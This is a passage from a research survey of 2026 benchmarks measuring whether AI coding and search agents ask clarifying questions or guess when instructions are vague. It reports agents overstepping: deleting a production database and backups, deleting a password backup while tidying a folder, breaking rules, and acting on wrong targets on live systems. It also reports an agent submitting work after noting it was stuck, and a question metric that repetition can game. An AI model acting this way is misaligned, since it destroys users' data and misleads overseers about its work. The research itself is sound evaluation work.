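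GPT-4.1 simulates the user and reveals only the removed details. In the MCP-Atlas version, the simulated user isn't allowed to guess or use common sense, and if the agent asks for several things at once, the user gives the ones it has and says it can't remember the rest.

The agent's instructions encourage questions. They say that an automatic grader will look for exact answers, warn that "This task may be missing critical information", and tell the agent to use the ask tool for missing details. Few real users would write such a warning, so the same models would probably ask less in ordinary use.

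### LHAW results by model

The five models date from September to December 2025. The table gives pass@3 on two of the three sources, along with the reported ask rate.

| Source and model | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
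| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% or 77% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Pu and colleagues report Gemini 3 Pro's gain on MCP-Atlas as 26 points in one table and 31 in another. Their count of MCP-Atlas runs with at least one question also implies ask rates of 63% for Opus 4.5 and 56% for Sonnet 4.5, which are lower than the rates they state.

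With a user available to answer questions, Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it had lost on MCP-Atlas. Nearly all of this came from the outcome-critical variants, where its success rose from 14% to 70%. On the divergent variants, it rose only from 73% to 77%. Opus 4.5 still failed 30% of the outcome-critical variants, even though the user had the answer and it could do all of these tasks with full instructions.

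Asking helped more when more details were missing. It raised Opus 4.5's score from 61% to 74% with one detail removed, and from 39% to 81% with two removed. The type of detail also mattered. Removing background context hardly hurt Opus 4.5, which still succeeded on 92% of those variants without asking, but there were only 12 of them. None of TheAgentCompany's variants are missing context, so LHAW provides little evidence about gaps such as who "the team" is.

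The models differed more on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, so its one-point drop is surely due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score without the ask tool, 79%, but it rarely asked when given the tool and gained nothing overall. Asking so rarely hurt its results in the outcome-critical variants, where it solved 48% of tasks with the ask tool but 96% of the same tasks with full instructions.

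GPT-5.2's 22-point gain may be too high, though. Without the ask tool, it failed on every outcome-critical variant of SWE-Bench Pro and succeeded on every divergent and benign one. This perfect split suggests that GPT-5.2's own runs were used to classify the variants. If so, some of its failures were bad luck, and it would have solved a few of those variants on a second try without asking. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same outcome-critical variants without help, which shows that many of them could be solved that way.

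In the office tasks, asking added only four to seven points for every model, whether it asked in 18% of runs (Gemini 3 Pro) or 87% (GPT-5.2). Even with full instructions, the models completed 54% to 69% of these tasks, which limited how much an answer could help. GPT-5.2 asked more often when it had to write an explicit plan first (80% of runs instead of 73%), but this didn't improve its results, with a pass@3 of 37% compared with 40% for the simplest prompt.

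### What each question is worth

Pu and colleagues measure gain per question, which is the improvement in score divided by the total number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points in pass@3, but GPT-5.2 asked about 2.6 times as many questions, so its gain per question was 0.07, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5.

They also tested whether an agent adjusts to how busy the user is. They added different descriptions of the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions and ran it on MCP-Atlas 300 times with each description. The score here is the average share of graded steps completed, which was 39.3% without the ask tool.

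| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in points | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a live session; the agent should not guess | 266 | 25.6 | 0.096 |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.099 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 | 0.125 |
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 | 0.135 |

Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when told the user was busy or when the task variant was benign. It averaged 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants with a waiting user and 0.22 on benign variants with a very busy one. So a sentence about the user's availability is a crude but workable way to tell an agent how disruptive a question would be.

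These numbers are hard to interpret because they divide the average gain per run by the total number of questions across all runs, so running the same test on twice as many tasks would halve them. Multiplying by the 300 runs gives a more useful figure. Each question raised the score of one run by about 38 points with no description of the user, and by about 40 with a very busy user.

The additional questions each achieved less than these averages suggest. With no description of the user, the agent asked 62 more questions than with the very busy user and scored 6.6 points higher, which is equivalent to raising one run's score by about 32 points for each extra question. With the waiting user, it asked a further 80 questions and gained another 2.3 points, or about nine points on one run per question. In the sales example, a 15-minute question that could save an hour of rework had to raise the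 chance of success by at least 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. By that standard, the 62 extra questions would have been worthwhile but the further 80 would not, provided the graded steps are a fair stand-in for success. A developer who chose the setting with the highest gain per question would tell the agent that the user is very busy, and would lose those 62 questions.

### What goes wrong with the questions

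Pu and colleagues used a language model to label seven kinds of failure in the MCP-Atlas runs that contained questions. It flagged poorly formed questions in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and questions about the wrong details in 35% to 47% of runs, depending on the agent. GPT-5.2 over-asked in 38% of its runs, compared with 8% to 22% for the other agents. Under-asking ranged from 21% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash.

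The most common fault in how agents formed questions was putting several into one message. Calling this a fault is debatable, because users may prefer one message with three questions to three separate interruptions. Pu and colleagues don't report comparing the language model's labels with human ones, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact percentages.

Agents under-asked in 48% of failed runs, compared with 26% of all runs with questions. Pu and colleagues think the quality of questions may explain why agents don't fully recover. That is plausible, but two of the three labels for under-asking apply only when the prompt lacks several critical details, and tasks with such prompts are harder anyway.

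### HiL-Bench and gaps that appear during the work

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), human experts added three to five information gaps, called blockers, to each of 300 tasks. The blockers were meant to be impossible for an agent to guess and hard to see at the start. Half of the tasks are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, where the agent turns a plain-language question into an SQL database query.

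Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One task requires a count of "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit for "quick". Another is about countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. A third requests figures for northern California but names schools in the south. The experts could change the code, the database and its documentation as well as the prompt.

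Each blocker must be realistic, arise from the existing task, prevent a correct result, and have one exact resolution. The agent must not be able to guess the resolution, infer it from what it can see, or learn it from the answer to another blocker. The experts rejected common defaults, such as three retries after an error, because an experienced developer could guess them. As a final check, reference models had to pass a task no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. Every task also went through five or six rounds of human review.

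An agent usually discovers a blocker only after it starts working. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and an ask tool but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. An interview with the user before the work starts, as Anthropic suggests for large features in Claude Code, would therefore miss most of these blockers.

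The ask tool in HiL-Bench is much stricter than LHAW's simulated user. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". A question that covers several blockers gets an answer to at most one, and a very broad question gets none. When Trinh and colleagues checked the model against human labels, it recognised 91% of the valid questions, so a few probably went unanswered.

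### How ASK-F1 scores the questions

Trinh and colleagues score questions on both precision and recall, because an agent could find every blocker by asking about everything. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers that those questions resolve. ASK-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

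Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks eight questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Precision is 4/8 = 0.5, recall is 4/5 = 0.8, and ASK-F1 is 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62. If the agent needed 50 questions to resolve the same four blockers, precision would fall to 0.08 and ASK-F1 to about 0.15.

An agent can raise its score by repeating relevant questions, because the formula counts each repeat as relevant. If the first agent asked its four good questions again, its precision would rise to 8/12 and its ASK-F1 to about 0.73, even though it would learn nothing new and waste more of the user's time.

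ASK-F1 also doesn't account for how much a wrong result would matter. In HiL-Bench an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so the agent that scores 0.62 still fails the task. An agent that resolved all five with 20 questions would score 0.4 but could pass. Most users would probably accept 12 extra questions if a wrong result meant days of rework, but not if it meant a minute. ASK-F1 ranks the agents the same way in both cases, so it is better for diagnosing how an agent asks than for choosing between agents.

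### HiL-Bench results

The main experiment used four models from February and March 2026 in SWE-agent, an open-source harness for programming agents. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask when it can't find something in its environment, according to the test's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

| Tasks and model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, agent can ask | Recall | Precision | ASK-F1 |
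|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| **Software repairs** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
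| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |

Across both kinds of task, Trinh and colleagues report that performance fell from 75–89% with full information to 4–24% when the agent had to decide whether to ask. The two GPT models mainly asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although these tasks have about four blockers each. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6, but only about a third of its questions targeted a blocker.

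All four models did worse on the software repairs. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know common programming patterns well and fall back on them when a requirement is unclear. A missing business definition in a database is easier to notice.

They also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs. It attributed most of the GPT models' reasoning failures to wrong beliefs, which fits their low recall, since an agent that is sure of a wrong fact has no reason to ask. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. This suggests that noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills, but the evidence is limited because the headline figure of 45% is a share of only 20 failures, from database runs in which Opus 4.6 had no ask tool. The paper also reports an experiment in training a smaller model to ask better questions.

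### Newer models and other harnesses

Trinh and colleagues also report that, among later models, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%. GPT-5.5 improved most over GPT-5.4 on software repairs, where the pass rate rose from 1% to 32% as recall rose from 27% to 55%. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 may be due to chance, because Scale Labs gives each score a margin of error of about five points either way. As of early October 2026, no HiL-Bench or LHAW results appear to have been published for that autumn's models.

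Results depended heavily on the harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents, using each product's default instructions and its own ask tool where it had one. Codex with GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had 3%. The agents hardly used the built-in ask tools, partly because some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to implementation.

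When the researchers then added written guidance on asking and a separate ask tool, Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded most to a blunt instruction that it must ask or fail the task, which raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more when the researchers stopped letting it skip questions that the existing code seemed to answer.

These instructions suit HiL-Bench, whose blockers are designed to have no answer in the code. In ordinary work the code often contains the answer, so an agent that isn't allowed to rely on it would ask many needless questions. The 53% shows that Codex can ask far more than it does by default, but these instructions might make it worse at everyday tasks.

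### Why the two tests differ in severity

The newer models in HiL-Bench scored far lower than the older ones in LHAW, so the difference must come mostly from the tests.

| | LHAW | HiL-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps per task | 1 or 2 | 3 to 5 |
| How the researchers made them | A language model deleted text from the prompt | Experts rewrote the prompt and often the environment |
| Pass@3 without asking | 39–47% on MCP-Atlas, 69–79% on SWE-Bench Pro | At most 5% for reference models |
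| What the agent knows at the start | A warning that information may be missing | A colleague is available for questions |
| Reply to a question about several gaps | Every removed detail it asks about | At most one |

Much of the drop occurs because the agent must resolve every blocker. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers on every attempt, it resolves all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Even with no other mistakes, at least one of three attempts would then succeed on about 34% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had similar results on the database tasks, where both resolved about 60% of blockers. An agent can therefore find most of the gaps and still have a pass@3 of 39%.

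LHAW's overall scores include many variants that never required a question. The outcome-critical variants of MCP-Atlas are more comparable to HiL-Bench, and Opus 4.5 succeeded on 70% of them when it could ask. That is still well above any result on HiL-Bench, probably because these variants had fewer gaps to find and the prompt had warned the agent about them.

### Deleted details and badly written requests

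When researchers delete a detail from a complete request, they know the right answer, can still use the original grader, and can compare each run with a fully specified one. That comparison isn't possible for a request that was vague from the start, because it has no complete version. Gulati and colleagues later used LHAW variants to study the timing of questions.

But the pipeline deletes phrases from complete requests, whereas people leave out what seems obvious to them or what they haven't decided yet. Deletions can also leave odd wording. Removing "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet task left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which a person is unlikely to write and which may alert an agent that something is missing. In a payroll task, the pipeline removed the instruction to calculate each employee's earnings, but the prompt still named the two source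 files and a column called "Total Earnings", so few agents would need to ask what to calculate.

HiL-Bench avoids such leftovers by requiring every modified task to read like a real request. However, it also excludes any gap that an agent could fill by searching or using a sensible default. Such gaps may be the majority in everyday requests, and an agent should fill them without asking. HiL-Bench can therefore show that an agent fails to ask questions it should have asked, but not how often it would ask unnecessary ones in normal work.

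Both tests also assume that the user has one exact answer. The spreadsheet task specifies one colour code, so an agent that picks another reasonable blue fails, even though a real user might be happy with any shade. Other users need help deciding, or give an answer that turns out to be wrong. An agent trained or tuned to do well on these tests could learn to ask for exact values that its users have never thought about.

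## Tests of whether agents ask or act on unclear instructions

In LHAW and HiL-Bench, an agent that asks a good question gets an answer. Several other tests from 2026 provide no answers and instead examine what the agent does when its instructions are unclear. Some agents finish the job but break a rule, which a check of the finished work alone would miss.

### What each kind of gap does to the work

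Huang and colleagues adapted the 48 tasks of *AM-BENCH* from two older test sets. The tasks include scheduling meetings, filtering bank transactions and repairing a network connection. Each task has one complete version and six unclear ones, which make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Every version ran three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models, from around mid-2026, were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. The harnesses were Codex, OpenClaw, NanoBot and NullClaw.

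A program checks whether the agent produced the right files or final state and took the required steps. It also checks the log of tool calls for broken rules. A run succeeds only if it passes both checks. The rules of the complete version apply to all seven versions, so an agent can fail for breaking a rule it never saw.

| Version | Completed | Kept the rules | Both | Tokens per run (thousands) | Runs with a question |
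|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 | 4.9% |

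Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points and unclear context lowered it by 51.3 points. Unclear context also added 66,600 tokens per run, an increase of about 60% over runs with full instructions. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay by the token. The agents probably used the extra tokens to open and compare sources that the full instructions would have ruled out.

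Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the rules fell by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing from the instructions, agents completed slightly more runs than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule.

In the complete version of the scheduling task, for example, the agent has to find three slots for a customer meeting without opening a protected profile or a packet of validation material. The tool descriptions warn that both contain private data and aren't needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings and adds an instruction to use any such material "that appears useful", so an agent that opens the packet is doing what its instructions suggest. The 4.7% compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to how agents handle ordinary requests, which leave rules out but don't usually encourage the agent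 to break them.

The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because a careful person might well check before opening the packet. The instructions still forbid access to clearly secret material, but the packet's description suggests that it is needed for the final submission. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in 5.8% of runs and broke a rule in more than half.

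Agents have the clearest reason to ask when the goal is missing. In one such task, the agent learns where an input file is and which data to avoid, but not what to do with the file. The agent can't find that out by searching, yet agents asked in under a third of runs with missing goals. They asked even less often when the goal was ambiguous, which fits Pu and colleagues' suggestion that a missing detail is easier to notice than a vague one.

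Some of the drop in completion is harmless, because a run that ends with a sensible question counts as incomplete. The results may also not carry over to long tasks, since runs averaged seven turns with full instructions and at most ten in the unclear versions, with a five-minute limit on each run.

### Estimating what unanswered questions were worth

Because nobody answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues had to estimate the gains from asking. When an agent asked no question, they kept the run's observed result. When it asked one, they substituted the average result of the three runs on the complete version of the same task, with the same model and harness.

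Let C be 1 if the run contains a question and 0 if it doesn't. J is the observed success, also 1 or 0, and F is the success rate of the matching complete runs. The estimated success of a run is then (1 − C) × J + C × F. The gain is the average of this figure minus the average of J, which comes to:

gain = share of runs that ask × (success rate of those runs with full information − their observed success rate)

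When goals were missing, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs. About 5% of those runs succeeded, compared with about 80% of the matching runs with full information. Giving agents the missing information whenever they asked would therefore raise the overall success rate by an estimated 24 points, or 0.318 × (0.80 − 0.05).

This calculation assumes that the user answers correctly and supplies everything that was missing, including details the agent didn't ask about. So an agent that asks only about a file format also gets credit for learning which data it may not open. The calculation also assumes that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. It doesn't count any rules the agent broke before asking, and it doesn't penalize the agent for asking.

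These assumptions probably make the estimates too high. In LHAW, where a simulated user did answer, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed 30% of the tasks that lacked an essential detail. If the answered runs in the worked example succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the gain would be 20 points. But agents might ask more often in normal use than they did here. Codex, for example, ran in non-interactive mode, with no user present to reply.

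The estimated gain was about 24 points for missing goals, 7 to 10 for ambiguous goals and unclear context, and about 3 for unclear constraints. Hardly any agents asked when constraints were missing, though those that did would have gained a lot, since 65% of the matching complete runs succeeded. The cost-benefit rule doesn't help an agent that has no reason to suspect a constraint exists, because such an agent estimates its chance of error as close to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend that users state the constraints first, then the result they want, and then the inputs.

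### Uncertain targets and dangerous actions

In 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that car-rental businesses relied on for software. The agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this incident and presents UnderSpecBench, a test of how agents handle unclear instructions. Its 69 tasks come from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, and include deleting old code branches and rolling back a release.

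They wrote a fully explicit instruction for each task and then varied it in three ways:

- intent: four levels, from a clearly stated action to vague wording
- target: four levels, from a unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects
- reach: two levels, from a contained development system to a shared or live system where a mistake affects other people and can't be undone

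This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 instructions in total. The files, tools and correct action are the same in all 32. Agents can act without confirmation, and asking a question ends the run. A program then compares the system's state before and after the run. It records a violation if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed, for example by using an overly broad command.

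Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models from late 2025, and DeepSeek-v4 is from 2026. OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with models from different companies.

| Harness and model | Correct action only | Violation | Violation, among runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
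| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a violation rate of 55.8% to 67.8%, but this counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4, which almost never asked, had the most violations but also the most correct actions, so a team that compared the agents only on correct actions would choose it.

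Agents had the most trouble when the target was uncertain. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were correct and stayed within bounds when the instruction named a unique target, compared with only 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but they still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% when the target was clear.

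In runs where agents acted on the vaguest targets, they guessed wrong about 91% of the time. Under the cost-benefit rule, a question is then worthwhile unless it causes more than 91% as much trouble as the mistake would. Asking which branch the user means takes a minute or two, so agents should have asked almost every time.

Under the rule, agents should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage, but they acted about as often on shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 47.1% of runs on shared or live systems and 42.0% on contained ones. Across all five configurations, refusals rose only from 0.5% on contained systems to 1.0% on shared or live ones.

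Ji and colleagues think agents ask about targets because the question is easy to form. An agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means. A live system is dangerous, but no particular fact is missing, so the agent has no obvious question to ask. The mixed effect of vague intent fits this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30% of runs when the intent was clear and 63% at the third level of vagueness, but only 50% at the vaguest level.

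If this explanation is right, training agents to spot missing facts won't be enough, because they also need to ask the user to confirm dangerous actions even when the instructions look complete. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests these two cases separately. An agent passes an ambiguous task if it asks which meaning the user intends, and a high-stakes task if it asks for confirmation before acting.

The evidence on reach is limited because Ji and colleagues used only two levels and changed only the wording, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way. The comparison between types of task is more worrying, because agents overstepped most often where mistakes spread furthest. They exceeded the proper scope in 14% to 38% of runs on self-contained objects such as branches and build files, but in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure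 and monitoring. Changes to these shared systems can easily affect more than the named target.

When an action is irreversible, telling the user afterwards is a poor substitute for asking first. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B sometimes carried out a cancellation even though a second record also matched the request. Under one test condition, its final message mentioned the other match in 63% of these runs, after the cancellation had gone through.

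### Removing a statement of consent

An agent can also overstep when the request is clear, because users rarely list everything it must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

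The researchers call an action overeager if the request didn't authorise it and it changes something or reads sensitive data. To see how much agents rely on explicit limits, they wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a block of text headed "Scope of consent". They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models from 2025 and early 2026.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the consent block | Without it |
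|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

The abstract reports a rise for Claude Code from 0% to 17.1% (13 of the 76 scenarios), a result obtained with GLM-4.6, a Chinese model. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the rise was 11.9 points.

The effect was much weaker in a larger set of 500 scenarios, in which Qu and colleagues also varied the style of the request, the files and other features. GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limits and 11.8% of those with explicit ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues had picked the 76 earlier scenarios by hand, and they describe the larger effect in that set as an upper bound for sensitive cases. In a repeat with newly generated scenarios, MiniMax-M2.7's overeager rate without the consent block was 6.6%, compared with 21.1% originally.

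Stating the limits is still worthwhile because it takes the user little time, but it does not always work. In one scenario with explicit limits, an agent decided that a folder was temporary leftovers and deleted it. The folder contained a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the company had to keep for legal compliance.

The automatic scoring was somewhat strict. Two people reviewed 50 runs, and their combined judgement confirmed 19 of the 25 that the program had flagged as overeager. All six disagreements came from one type of scenario.

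### The effect of the harness on asking

In *AM-BENCH*, ask rates varied more between harnesses than between models. Averaged over the six unclear versions, they ranged from 8.5% to 26.6% across the four harnesses and from 6.8% to 18.2% across the five models. The results for each pairing of harness and model show that one harness, NullClaw, accounts for most of this difference.

| Ask rate on unclear versions | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
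|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

Without NullClaw, the harnesses' average ask rates differ by only about two points, less than the differences between models. NullClaw's effect varies by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked about 16 times as often in NullClaw as in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked nearly twice as often in OpenClaw as in NullClaw. Developers therefore can't rely on a harness's average ask rate to predict how often a particular model will ask.

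Because its agents asked more questions, NullClaw might have had the highest success rate of the four harnesses if users had answered. Its observed success rate on the unclear versions was 19.9%, below Codex's 22.2%, but its estimated rate with answers was 36.0%, compared with 29.6% for Codex. Some of the questions were unnecessary, however. Even with complete instructions, agents in NullClaw asked questions roughly six percentage points more often than agents in the other harnesses.

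From their UnderSpecBench results, Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask comes mainly from the model, and that the harness affects whether it leads to a question. In the OpenCode harness, ask rates ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 38.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Moving Haiku to Claude Code raised its rate by only six percentage points. Codex-5.1-mini changed more, from 10.5% in OpenCode to 31.8% in Codex. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they didn't test this by adding or removing an ask tool.

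The additional questions from Codex-5.1-mini didn't make it safer. Its violation rate was 32.2% in OpenCode and 32.6% in Codex, while its rate of correct actions fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. Runs that ended with only a plan or a dry run also fell, from 25.7% to 18.6%. On balance, the new questions replaced correct actions, plans and dry runs. A harness that makes an agent ask more often is useful only if the agent asks when it would otherwise have guessed wrong.

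The harness also affects how often agents overstep. In Qu and colleagues' 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Google's Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. They attribute the low rate in OpenHands to it asking before it continues. However, they had switched off confirmation prompts in every harness for the test, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

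OpenHands doesn't seem to be safer in general, either. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same four harnesses with five models. OpenHands with GLM-5 had the highest overeager rate of the 20 harness-model pairs, at 57.2%, and Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest, at 4.8%. The harness explained 56% of the variation between pairs and the model 21%, with the rest due to particular combinations. The method steers runs towards the scenarios most likely to make each pair act overeagerly, so the rates are higher than they would be on randomly chosen scenarios. They also aren't comparable with the rates in the first study.

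The tests in this section that measure how often agents ask don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the leading models of September 2026. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tests two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the agent harnesses Claude Code and Codex. The agents had to question a simulated user and then write the requirements for a piece of software. In the harnesses, their questions were more effective but the finished documents were worse, so asking better questions evidently doesn't ensure that an agent uses the answers well. With a simulated expert who picked at details, the score for matching the requirements was 15.2% lower for Claude and 24.0% lower for GPT in the harness than without it.

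## Questions during web search and everyday app tasks

A request can look complete until the agent starts working on it. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to return "the shirt I bought last week". The agent finds that there were several shirts only when it opens the order history. HiL-Bench hid gaps of this kind in code and databases, where the user knew the exact answer. In a web search, the user usually doesn't know the answer but may remember something that shows which game, match or city they meant.

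The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the tests below are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the results cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### How an early mistake spreads through a search

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions that an agent can answer only by chaining several searches. Most are in Chinese. The researchers started with precise questions and made them unclear at 463 points, in four ways:

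| Type of ambiguity | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 176 | A studio's game that "won an award", when two of its games did |
| Factual error | 125 | The "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname for the Netherlands |
| Version | 109 | A footballer's appearance as a substitute in March or April, when there were two |
| Criteria | 53 | The "top three" beer festivals, which could mean the world's or China's |

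Each question consists of a series of checkpoints. At each one, the agent can search, ask a simulated user for clarification, or give its answer for that step. If the agent asks about the actual ambiguity, the user gives a clue; otherwise, the user replies that this isn't the point that needs clarifying.

One question begins with the Chinese studio Pathea Games. In the precise version, the agent has to identify the Pathea game that won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards, *My Time at Sandrock*. It must then find the game that *Sandrock* is a sequel to, that game's publisher, another award-winning game from the same publisher, and finally a date in that last game's business history.

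In the unclear version, the only detail given about the Pathea game is that it won an award, which is also true of *My Time at Portia*. An agent that picks *Portia* can still find a publisher, but Tao and colleagues point out that every later step is then about the wrong thing and no search returns an error. An agent that asks which award the user means learns about the bronze prize and can identify the game with another search. It faces the same problem two steps later, because three of the publisher's games have won awards.

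An agent that read the whole question carefully could resolve the first ambiguity without asking, since the question calls the game a sequel and, of the two games, only *Sandrock* is one. The test also doesn't measure the full damage a mistake can do, because the simulated user is instructed to end the run at the first wrong answer. The agent therefore never does the hours of misdirected work that a real user might have to throw away.

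Tao and colleagues ran each model with and without a hint that the question might be ambiguous. Even without the hint, they instructed agents to use the ask tool if searching didn't settle the answer.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Questions per task without hint | Questions per task with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
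| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 0.07 | 0.42 |

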